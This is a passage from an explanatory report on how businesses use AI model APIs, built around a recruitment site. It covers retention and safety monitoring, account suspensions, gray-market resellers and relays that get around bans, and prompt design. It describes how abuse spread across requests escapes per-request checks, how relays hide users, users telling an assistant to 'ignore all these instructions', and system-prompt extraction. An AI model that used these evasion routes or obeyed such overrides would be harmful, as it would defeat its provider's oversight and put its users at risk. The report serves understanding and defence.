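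A provider that stores nothing can check each request only as it arrives, so it can miss abuse that shows only across several requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of several requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. On a recruitment site, the equivalent might be a fake employer who uses the ranking to pick out applicants who seem isolated and short of money. Each request would look like normal ranking, and only the series would reveal the fraud. If the provider learns in June how such a fraud works, it can't search May's requests for other victims.

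Anthropic at first put oversight ahead of privacy for its most capable models, requiring 30-day retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors, even for business customers (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). In September it announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes it as storage in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, with automatic monitoring that sends its findings directly to the customer. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but the customer pays the cloud company for storage and traffic.

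Under zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may also keep flagged content.

### OpenAI's Private Intelligence

OpenAI introduced Private Intelligence, a package for business customers, on 29 September 2026 to address the same problem. One part, Private Safety Processing, is meant to allow safety review without OpenAI storing readable content. The other, Private Inference, is meant to hide the text from OpenAI while the model processes it.

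OpenAI had previewed the safety review a month earlier in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer first sets up storage that it controls. OpenAI's automated systems then examine related requests and replies together for patterns that no single request would reveal. If they find one, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the problem, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff can act on this information but can't read the conversation. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to show them the relevant text. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

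"Without stored content" is therefore a loose description, because the content is still stored. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Gogia also argued that zero retention only moves the burden of investigation to the customer. The recruitment site then has to keep a new archive of candidates' conversations, secure it and eventually delete it. A court that could no longer get the text from OpenAI could ask the site for it.

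OpenAI's documentation explains the intended design fairly clearly but gives much less information about how well it works. The August post has no figures for how much misuse the system catches or how often it raises false alarms. False alarms matter because OpenAI's staff can't read the text that would clear an innocent customer unless the customer hands it over. Gogia considered the architecture feasible and expected verifying it to be the difficult part. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team building this kind of infrastructure, names trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates as challenges. Updates are difficult because a customer who has checked one version of the reviewing software knows little about the next.

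The August post calls zero retention "a clear promise", but the current terms allow exceptions. OpenAI may make models ineligible for zero retention for specific customers after telling them in writing. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI has good reason to want this power, but a hospital or recruitment site that chose a model for its zero retention could have to find another at short notice.

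Private Safety Processing also doesn't protect the text while the model is reading it. Private Inference is supposed to do that through confidential computing, which uses special hardware to isolate the data even from the company that operates the machine. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes "attested" environments, meaning that outsiders can verify their security. OpenAI began testing the feature with a small group of customers in late November 2026, and 凤凰网 reported that it was still in alpha, with no published price. Until it is widely available, most customers have to trust OpenAI's contracts and internal controls for this step.

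### Who answers to the candidate

The candidate has no contract with the model provider, so in the European Union her rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions.

An employer who uses the ranking to fill a vacancy is normally the controller for its applicants' data. The site is then the employer's processor, and the model provider is a sub-processor, a processor hired by another processor. But if the site offers the assistant to candidates for its own purposes, the site is the controller and the provider is its processor, so the site can be both a processor and a controller for the same CV.

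The data processor also depends on the service used to access the model. Anthropic is the processor for its own API and for Claude Platform on AWS, but AWS is the processor for Amazon Bedrock.

A contract can't settle the roles entirely, because they legally depend on who actually makes the decisions. A provider that trained a model on CVs for its own benefit would become a controller for that use. The provider's role is less clear for flagged content. If it keeps a candidate's message for two years to enforce its own policy, it is at least partly pursuing its own purposes, so one can reasonably argue that it is a controller for that copy.

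If a candidate asks to see her data, the controller has to answer, normally within a month, and its processors have to help. For the ranking, she would write to the employer, which would ask the site. The site would search its own database and any safety archive, and ask the provider about the rest. The provider files its logs under the site's account and has no index of candidates' names, so it may have no practical way to find hers unless the site has kept the IDs of the API requests about her. The 30-day logs may also have expired by the time anyone replies.

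Deletion works along the same chain, but the right to deletion has limits. An employer may, for example, need to keep an application to defend itself against a discrimination claim. If the candidate is entitled to deletion, the site has to delete her record from its own database and separately delete any file it uploaded to OpenAI.

Sending European data abroad requires a further legal basis. This is usually either a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately or standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms that bind the recipient. A company relying on the clauses must also check that the destination's laws don't undermine them. For the United States, the adequacy decision covers only companies that have certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023. The EU's General Court upheld that framework in September 2025, and the challenger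 appealed. The EU's highest court struck down both of the framework's predecessors, so a careful company would also have the clauses in place.

Choosing a region gives a customer only partial control over where its data goes. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but runs models within the chosen region in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British site that picks the United Kingdom gets storage there, but OpenAI may process its candidates' messages elsewhere. Billing records and usage statistics can also leave the region. Regions outside the United States require OpenAI's approval, and regional service costs 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

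### Before the first CV goes out

The simplest protection is to send less data. The assistant can explain how long a decision usually takes without the candidate's name. For text it has to send, the site could first run Privacy Filter on its own machines. OpenAI released this open-weight model in April 2026 to find and mask personal details. Masking a name doesn't make a CV anonymous, because a job title, an employer and a few dates are often enough to identify someone, in which case the GDPR still applies.

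The site should also write down, for each feature that handles personal data:

- which company is the processor, under which contract, with a dated copy of the terms
- how long each kind of stored data lasts, including cached text and uploaded files
- whether zero retention covers the exact account, model and feature in use. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, and the site can't rely on an error message if it uses a feature that falls outside the arrangement
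- where the provider stores the data, where it runs the model, and the legal basis for any transfer
- the request identifiers that belong to each candidate, and who will use them when she asks for access or deletion
- what the site has told candidates about all this, including the exceptions for court orders and flagged content.

The GDPR requires a formal impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Ranking job applicants with a language model will almost certainly require one, and these records would supply much of the information needed for it.

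## Who is admitted to an API and who can be cut off

A provider has to accept the recruitment site as a customer before the site can send its first request, and the provider can later cut off the site's access. Both decisions rest mainly on a contract that the provider wrote and the site accepted by signing up.

### Opening an account

Most developers get API access within minutes. In early 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, tried to sign up with five providers. According to Landymore in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was meant for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated a talking teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

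Anthropic's platform was one of the three, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, so asking the question didn't keep the bear off it. NBC News also found that Anthropic showed its extra rules on products for minors to developers who registered as organisations, but not to those who registered as individuals.

In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations that wanted access to certain advanced models to submit a person's government-issued ID. Each ID could be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days.

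Access also depends on location. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China or Russia. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries it doesn't serve.

A new customer starts with low limits on requests and tokens per minute. In 2025, OpenAI's first paid tier required $5 in payments, and its highest tier required $1,000 in payments and 30 days since the first payment. These tiers protect the provider against unpaid bills and slow down anyone who opens an account to abuse the API.

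The most capable models and the most sensitive uses need individual approval. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, which were to put the model's ability to find software flaws to defensive use. OpenAI has a programme in which its models refuse fewer requests from vetted security professionals. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require advance approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, and for any service that lets third parties reach OpenAI's models directly. A gateway therefore needs approval, but the recruitment site doesn't, because it only uses a model to run its own features.

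### What the developer owes its end users

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) made customers responsible for everything that happened under their account, including what end users did through the application. If a job site built an assistant on the API and a candidate got it to write threats to a former boss, the site was responsible.

Under the current usage policies, customers may not automate actions that materially affect people in areas such as employment, housing, credit or medicine unless a person reviews them. An employer who uses a model to rank 300 applications complies if they read all of them, but not if they let the site automatically reject the bottom 200. Many employers will read only the top 30 and hire someone, and the policies don't make clear whether the other 270 count as reviewed.

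If a candidate asks a job site's assistant whether her visa allows her to take a particular job, a tailored answer may count as legal advice, which the policies forbid without a suitably licensed professional. If the site lists apprenticeships, some candidates will be under 18, and the site must keep harmful content away from them. Anthropic told NBC News that developers using its API must use age-appropriate safeguards and tell users that the product uses AI. The site also can't use the model to infer sensitive facts about applicants or, in most cases, to judge the emotions of people at work.

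The site makes all these promises to the provider. A candidate normally can't enforce them, and the provider often can't check whether they are kept. OpenAI receives a CV and returns an assessment, but it can't see whether anyone at the employer then read the CV.

### From a flagged request to a closed account

OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications in November 2022, and since then enforcement has mostly started with classifiers and other monitoring of live traffic. According to OpenAI's developer guide in 2025, when an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly looked like attempts at dangerous biology, OpenAI returned an error and sent a warning email. If the requests continued, usually for seven days, it ended the organisation's access to the model. Developers could also attach a scrambled identifier for each end user, which let OpenAI block one person instead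 of everyone using the application. The recruitment site should do this, since otherwise one candidate's requests could get the whole assistant cut off.

Under OpenAI's 2023 terms, either side could end the agreement over a serious breach that the other failed to fix within 30 days. OpenAI could act faster by suspending a customer if the law required it, if it saw a credible risk of harm or liability, or after repeated or material policy violations. It promised only "reasonable efforts" to give notice and a chance to fix the problem before suspending a customer. The current usage policies let anyone who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake appeal, but they don't include a deadline for the decision or identify who makes it.

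Few figures are available on how providers admit users and cut them off in practice. Anthropic's transparency hub reported about 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, along with 52,000 appeals, of which 1,700, or roughly one in thirty, succeeded. That could mean that Anthropic rarely bans anyone by mistake, or that its appeals process rarely finds the mistakes. Many of the accounts presumably belonged to fraudsters who didn't appeal, and the totals don't separate firms with finished products from people who had just opened a chat account.

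### Why a provider might need this power

Toby Shevlane, a governance researcher, argued in *Structured Access* (2022) that developers should let people use a model through an interface instead of publishing it for anyone to copy. The interface would limit what people can do with the model and stop them from modifying or copying it.

Suppose someone finds a way to make a model explain how to sabotage a water treatment plant. If the model runs only on the provider's machines, the provider can search any logs it has kept for others who used the method, block it for every customer the same day, and withdraw the model if the fix fails. The company that trained the model can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. It can release a safer version, but the old copies will still work, and anyone who has one can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it.

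Controlled access also lets a provider choose who can use a model, instead of only whether to publish it. For example, it can give a hospital's security team access to a model that it withholds from a new customer with a prepaid card. No provider has yet foreseen every misuse of a model before release, and controlled access doesn't require it to.

This argument is strong for models that could do severe damage. But it depends on the provider noticing misuse, acting on what it finds, and using the power only for safety.

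### Why the power worries people

OpenAI's policies on when the recruitment site must have a person review a hiring decision also cover education, insurance, migration and essential government services. A legislature regulating all of these would have to debate the rules and answer to voters, whereas OpenAI announced its latest changes on 21 October 2026 and put them into force 30 days later.

A provider can also have commercial reasons for a rule that it defends on safety grounds. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' output to train models meant to replace its own models or services. It says that such copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, which is a real danger. But the ban also applies to competitors with excellent safeguards. It might apply to the recruitment site too, if the site trained a small ranking model on GPT-6 Luna's assessments and then stopped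 paying for Luna. Some customers' contracts allow exceptions, and the 2023 terms let customers train classifiers for their own use.

People often argue that companies may choose their customers, and that a developer who dislikes one provider's rules can switch to another. This is reasonable while several good models are for sale and switching is easy. The argument is much weaker if the leading providers adopt similar rules, or if a developer gets only a few days' notice before losing access.

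### The teddy bear

PIRG built a fake bear because of what it found when it tested real toys. Its report *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), published on 13 November 2025, covered tests of four toys with chatbots inside. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Customers could choose which company's model Kumma used. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Kumma explained sexual fetishes at length and asked which would be the most fun to explore. With a model from the French provider Mistral, it suggested where to find knives and pills and explained how to light matches.

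Within a week OpenAI had suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies", as quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). OpenAI cited its ban on exploiting, endangering or sexualising anyone under 18. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and announced a safety audit of all of them. It resumed sales after what it called a full week of review, and the news agency AFP found the Kumma teddy bear on sale again, as eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported.

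FoloToy's website now listed two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI didn't answer when Landymore asked whether it had lifted the suspension. Months later FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or bought access through a reseller. Without more information from OpenAI, a parent can't tell which of these happened or whether the suspension had any effect.

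The case gives some support to structured access. OpenAI could suspend the toymaker within days, which would have been impossible if the toymaker had been running a downloaded model. But although OpenAI had classifiers to detect harm to minors, the public learned of the problem from people who bought a bear and talked to it. The suspension also couldn't affect the advice about knives and matches, because that came from Mistral's model.

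When PIRG tested Kumma again a year later, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The suspension may have helped, but how much is unknown because FoloToy had also changed its filters and models under heavy bad publicity. A plastic bunny from the Chinese company Alilo gave sexually explicit answers in both years. Alilo had advertised it as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

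The bunny may not be unusual. PIRG found more than 20 toys whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models and five whose sellers claimed to use Google's, although Google bans developers from using them in products for under-18s. Some sellers misspelled the models' names, so not all the claims are reliable. If a provider asked every new customer about children's products, it would at least have a list to check such claims against.

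OpenAI's policies also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", which could plausibly cover what PIRG did when it built its own bear on OpenAI's platform. The rule makes sense against people who probe for weaknesses to exploit them, but OpenAI should exempt consumer groups, since one of them, PIRG, found the problem with Kumma.

### The coding tool

Windsurf sold a code editor that let software engineers use models from several providers, and Claude was a favourite. In spring 2025 news organisations reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 on 22 May, it didn't give Windsurf direct access. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote that Anthropic had also cut off nearly all of Windsurf's capacity for the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, with less than five days' notice.

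Windsurf lost its access to Claude, though nobody had accused it of misuse. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, which was planning to buy Windsurf. He also said that computing capacity was short and that Anthropic wanted to keep it for lasting partners. Windsurf looked for capacity at other hosts and let its customers connect their own Anthropic accounts, so engineers could still use Claude, but less conveniently. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Another AI company, Cognition, then bought Windsurf, which regained access to Claude.

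Both of Kaplan's reasons make business sense. A company with too few chips has to turn some customers away, and few firms would choose to supply their main rival. But Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code, so it was limiting its competitors' access to models they needed. The argument for structured access doesn't justify this, but the power a provider needs to cut off dangerous customers also lets it cut off those who are merely inconvenient.

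### Countries and owners

Providers sometimes cut off customers for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in countries it didn't support, including China, that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. It gave them about two weeks' notice and little explanation beyond their location. Chinese providers quickly offered to take on the affected customers.

Anthropic explained its September 2025 ownership rule more fully, arguing that governments such as China's can force companies under their control, wherever they operate, to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also said that some of these companies had used foreign subsidiaries to get access.

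A U.S. Senate bill, the *S. 5252 BLADE Act* (2026), proposes a different test. It would define a "person of concern" partly by where a foreign company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If two unrelated Chinese companies each held 30% of a software firm in Singapore, Anthropic's rule would exclude the firm because together they own 60%. Under the bill, the firm might have no Chinese parent, and its status would depend on whether it operated under a Chinese company's direction or control.

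Companies can also change their ownership structure faster than anyone can update a list of named companies. The Atlantic Council argues that controls based only on named companies and countries already lag behind the market they target. It supports export controls on advanced AI but wants them to cover the whole market, including subsidiaries and resellers.

Broad rules can also exclude people they weren't meant to cover. *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that in October 2026 several holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, a rule about where users are located has been used to exclude people by nationality.

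### When the government is involved

The Pentagon was a customer powerful enough to fight a provider's restrictions. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of military work. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

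People who fear automated surveillance can see this as structured access at its best, because a provider refused a use that the law might have allowed. Others can object that a private company tried to overrule an elected government on defence. Both views have some merit, and the underlying problem is that Congress hadn't settled the question. OpenAI has since added its own limits to its usage policies, which require human judgment over the use of force and prohibit mass domestic surveillance.

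Governments can also use a provider's control over access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that the United States has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Supporters of structured access tend to overlook that once a provider can switch off a model for everyone, a government can order it to do so, and customers who have broken no rule lose the model too.

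### Buying access from someone else

People whom a provider refuses can often buy access from someone it has admitted. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other American models, according to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) describes how such resellers advertise openly on shopping and messaging sites, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

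Gray-market resellers can charge as little as a tenth of the official price. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarises a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, explains how. Some resellers collect free trial credits, split one subscription among many customers or exploit student discounts. Others use stolen credit cards. Specialists supply them with phone numbers, false credentials and people willing to have their faces scanned. ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, so the details are less certain than the existence of the trade. Providers ban the trade. OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, for example, prohibit selling or giving away credits and allow the company to close the account immediately.

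Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers over eight days in 2026 and later counted more than 80,000. These servers pool accounts and pass on their customers' requests. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11% of them, so no single hosting company could shut down the relay trade. Most of the relays ran free software that one developer publishes on GitHub. The software's sponsors include seven sellers of residential proxies, which make traffic look as if it comes from ordinary homes.

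American providers worry most about distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Most of these accounts may not have looked suspicious individually, so Anthropic had to notice what they had in common.

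Team Cymru couldn't establish whether the relays it found were being used for distillation. Seventeen of them sent about 58 times as much data to Anthropic's API as they got back, which could fit large-scale automated querying but could equally be ordinary work. An application resends the whole conversation at every turn, so the ratio grows as the conversation gets longer. The short chat used earlier to explain billing has a ratio of nearly 8 to 1 after ten turns and would reach 58 to 1 after about 86. Coding agents often take that many steps, and they also send the long files they read.

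Buying API access from a reseller is risky for the customer too. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, tested a model that a reseller sold as Gemini 2.5 on multiple-choice medical questions. It got 37% right, compared with about 84% for the real model through Google's API, presumably because the reseller had substituted a cheaper model. Resellers also record customers' requests and sell the logs. If an employee of the recruitment site bought a cheap key from a reseller, thousands of CVs could end up in another company's training data.

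Identity checks establish who opened an account, but a relay can then put hundreds of strangers behind it, and the provider sees only the relay. Stricter checks will raise the price of a fraudulent account and stop some casual abuse, but they will also make the accounts that pass more valuable. The burden falls hardest on honest people who have no passport or one the provider won't accept. Providers probably gain more by watching how accounts behave after admission, especially groups of accounts that behave alike, though this conflicts with the zero-retention promises some customers rely on.

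### What a fair cut-off would require

OpenAI's 2023 terms required it to give at least 30 days' notice before changing the terms in ways that materially affected customers, unless the law required faster action, but it could suspend a customer with much less notice. A later OpenAI services agreement requires the company to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, which would let it stop paying but wouldn't keep its application running.

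How much notice a provider gives before cutting off a customer should depend on the reason. If a toy is telling children how to light matches, the provider should cut it off first and discuss it afterwards. If the provider is short of chips or dislikes the customer's new owner, nobody is in danger, so the customer should get enough time to move to another provider. The recruitment site spent two months adjusting its system prompt, so it would need about 90 days' notice, and five days would be useless.

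When a provider cuts off a developer, its notice should name the rule and the conduct that broke it, in enough detail for an innocent developer to find the cause. Explaining the detection method would teach fraudsters to avoid it, as providers point out, but a provider can name the affected feature and the dates of the offending requests without revealing how it found them. If one end user caused the problem, the provider should block that person and leave the application running.

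Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal and answer it by a set deadline. There is a precedent for most of this in a 2019 European Union regulation for online marketplaces and app stores. It required them to give business users reasons for a suspension, 30 days' notice before ending the service, and an internal complaints system, with exceptions for legal duties and repeated violations. The regulation wasn't written for model APIs, but a developer cut off from an API is in much the same position as a trader removed from a marketplace.

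When the public has an interest in a suspension, the provider should also confirm whether it is still in force. OpenAI announced that it had suspended FoloToy, but parents who saw GPT-5.1 on the toymaker's website two weeks later could not find out whether the suspension still applied.

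## Giving the model instructions, documents and tools

A new API account gives the recruitment site a model that has no information about the site's vacancies or the candidate who is typing. The site's developers have to supply that information in the text of each request and write the software that acts on the replies.

### Building the assistant

The site's staff start with the system prompt, which is mostly a list of their decisions: the assistant answers questions about vacancies and applications, relies only on the documents supplied with the question, never estimates anyone's chances of an interview, and offers to fetch a person when it can't answer. Each rule uses tokens on every turn, so the staff should be able to say which failure or duty it addresses. The system prompt is also a bad place for secrets, because candidates can often coax a model into revealing it. An employer's private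 salary ceiling, for example, is safe only if it never enters the request.

The model also needs facts, such as whether a nursing post in Leeds allows remote work. Pasting in every vacancy would be slow and expensive, so the site uses retrieval to add only the few relevant passages to the request. The site first cuts its job adverts and help pages into passages of a few hundred words. A small model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a candidate asks a question, the site computes an embedding for the question too and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. OpenAI began offering to do all this on its own servers in November 2023.

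Sending three 300-token passages with each question would add 540 million input tokens a month to the assistant's traffic. Without caching, this would cost $4,320 on Claude Fable 5.2 and $54 on GPT-6 Luna.

Retrieval makes invented answers less likely, but the model will repeat mistakes in the documents. If the search returns last year's advert, the model will give the candidate last year's salary. The site should therefore delete expired adverts from the index, and its code should search only documents the candidate is allowed to see. Keeping recruiters' notes out of the search results protects them much better than telling the model in the system prompt to keep them confidential.

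The site's software also has to read the reply, so the request specifies a fixed format with three fields: the answer, the number of the passage that supports it, and whether a person should take over. In 2023, OpenAI's JSON mode guaranteed that a reply was valid JSON, but not that it contained particular fields. Providers have since added ways to enforce the fields, but a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. The site can at least check that the passage number belongs to a passage it sent.

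Some of the site's decisions don't require the model to write prose. OpenAI's Decisions API, previewed in September 2026, has Luna choose from preset options in a fraction of a second. The site could use it to sort incoming messages into "vacancy question", "application question" and "needs a person". Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, found that the API beat a rival product, Jev, on speed and accuracy in a few early tests but trailed it in broader ones.

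The site uses tool calling to answer questions about one person's application, because the answers are in its database rather than in documents and may change every day. It sends the model a description of each available function, including its name, purpose and inputs. The table shows the steps of one complete call, starting with a logged-in candidate's question.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
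|---|---|---|
| Question | "Has the hospital made a decision on my application?" | Candidate |
| Model's request | `get_application_status` with `{"application_id": "A-4417"}` | The model chooses, from functions the developer has described |
| Permission check | The site's server confirms that A-4417 belongs to the account that is logged in | Developer |
| Result | `{"status": "under review", "decision_due": "18 December"}` | Developer runs the function, and the employer entered the data |
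| Answer | "Not yet. The hospital expects to decide by 18 December." | The model writes it, and the developer can check or block it |

The model has no direct access to the database, and its function call has no effect unless the site's server runs the function. If the model gets a digit wrong and outputs A-4471, the server should refuse the request, whatever justification the output includes. The server must take the candidate's identity from the login, because if it accepted a name or account number from the model's text, a candidate could type in somebody else's.

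Before sending a message to the model, the site can reject files of the wrong type, remove details the model doesn't need, and run a classifier to detect threats or signs of a crisis. Before displaying the model's reply, it can look for links to other websites, phrases that promise an interview, and dates that don't match the database. Ordinary code can do most of this, and it gives the same result every time.

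The assistant also needs a way to hand over to a person. It should do so when a candidate asks for a person, needs an adjustment for a disability, or asks what her visa allows. The site should pass on the conversation so that she doesn't have to start again. Staff time for these handovers costs far more than tokens. If 2% of 100,000 monthly conversations go to staff and each takes six minutes, that is 200 hours of work a month, more than one full-time job. If the site doesn't budget for this, requests for a person may go unanswered.

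### When fine-tuning is worth its cost

Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach the model facts about the site. Vacancies change daily, and the site would have to retrain the model to correct one. Fine-tuning works better for habits that are hard to describe but easy to show with examples, such as a house style or a consistent way of sorting job titles.

At OpenAI's November 2023 prices, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo cost three times as much per token as the ordinary model. Without retrieval, the recruitment assistant would have cost $1,350 a month on the ordinary model and $2,610 on a fine-tuned one, even if fine-tuning had let the site cut its system prompt from 1,000 tokens to 200. GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger model, would have cost $14,700, so fine-tuning would have saved about $12,000 a month if it made GPT-3.5 Turbo good enough to replace GPT-4 Turbo.

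Training the model on a thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each, three times through, would have cost $24. Collecting a thousand good examples and testing the result costs more, and developers must repeat much of that work when the provider retires the base model.

The benefit may also shrink as models improve. OpenAI's early results suggested that getting a meaningful improvement from fine-tuning took more work with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. OpenAI has now closed fine-tuning to new users, so the site would have to use another provider or an open-weight model. Extensive fine-tuning can also change the site's legal duties. The site should first try a better prompt, retrieval and a few worked examples in the request. Fine-tuning makes sense if the task is narrow and stable, the volume is large, and the site can measure that a small model still falls short.

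### Whose instructions come first

Several parties give the model instructions, which sometimes conflict. The provider trains general rules into the model and may add hidden text. The developer writes the system prompt. The employer, as deployer, may want the assistant to mention the company's childcare scheme. The candidate may ask the assistant to ignore all these instructions and write a poem instead.

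The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, ranked the provider's instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's in 2024. The developer can therefore narrow what the assistant does but can't switch off the provider's safety rules, and the user can change only what the developer has left open. Text in quotations, files and tool results ranks below all three, and by default the model should treat any instructions in it as information.

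Model APIs generally have no separate field for instructions from the deployer, such as an employer using a job site's assistant. The model receives the employer's instructions only if the site copies them into the system prompt, where they have the same priority as the site's own rules. An employer who could write anything there could tell the assistant to discourage applicants over 50, so the site should offer employers a few settings or review what they write.

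All the layers reach the model as one text, so the ranking depends on the model's training, and no software enforces it. The model usually gives the higher layers more weight, but it does so less reliably when the rules are complicated or the conversation is long. A rule that must hold every time, such as who may see an application, belongs in the server's code.

The layers also make the model's behaviour hard to explain. A developer can't see the provider's hidden instructions, an employer normally can't see the developer's, and a candidate sees neither. Some system prompts include an instruction to keep them confidential, so asking the assistant isn't a reliable way to find out what its instructions are.

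### Does it matter where a fact is placed?

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model treats people differently when the system prompt, rather than the user, tells it who they are. The study used six models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 50 descriptions covering race, politics, religion, union membership, health, and sex or gender. Each description appeared in the system prompt ("You are talking to...") or in the user's message ("I am..."). In other versions, the model got only hints, such as what the person likes and celebrates.

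In the first experiment, the researchers told the model which group its reader belonged to and asked for 200 words on each of the 50 groups. A separate program scored how negative each text was. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the score when the reader belongs to group *i* and the text describes group *j*, then the bias for group *j* is

*B*(*j*) = max *s*(*i*, *j*) − min *s*(*i*, *j*),

with the maximum and minimum taken over all readers *i*. A model that describes centrists in the same tone to everybody scores 0 for centrists. The researchers averaged this over all 50 groups, once for each placement, and subtracted the user-message average from the system-prompt average.

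| Maker | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |

The gap was positive for five of the six models and larger for the bigger model in each pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as defenders of an unequal status quo when the system prompt identified the reader as a socialist, but described them neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from both sides, when the reader identified himself as a socialist in a message.

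In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, including loans, disaster relief and organ transplants. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when a user said he was Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt said so. Four cases form six pairs, and the two rankings disagree on one of them, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Gemini also switched to slang. With explicit descriptions, the system prompt moved rankings further from the neutral ones than the user's message did in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. With hints, the user's message moved them further in the larger models.

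The study has a serious weakness, because the two placements used different wording. Only the system prompt included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that follows instructions well should slant its answers more when given that instruction, which might also explain why the larger models showed bigger gaps. The results therefore don't show how much of the effect comes from position. They still show that an ordinary-looking line in a system prompt can change both tone and rankings without the user's knowledge, which is enough to support the study's recommendation that audits include system prompts.

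This matters for the recruitment site's ranking feature, where the person asking is the recruiter. The study's descriptions covered only the person asking and had nothing to do with the merits of the cases. If the site adds "You are helping a recruiter at a Catholic hospital" to make the summaries friendlier, it may also change the order of the applicants. The site can leave the line out, or run the same applications with and without it to see whether the order changes.

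### From plugins to a shared standard

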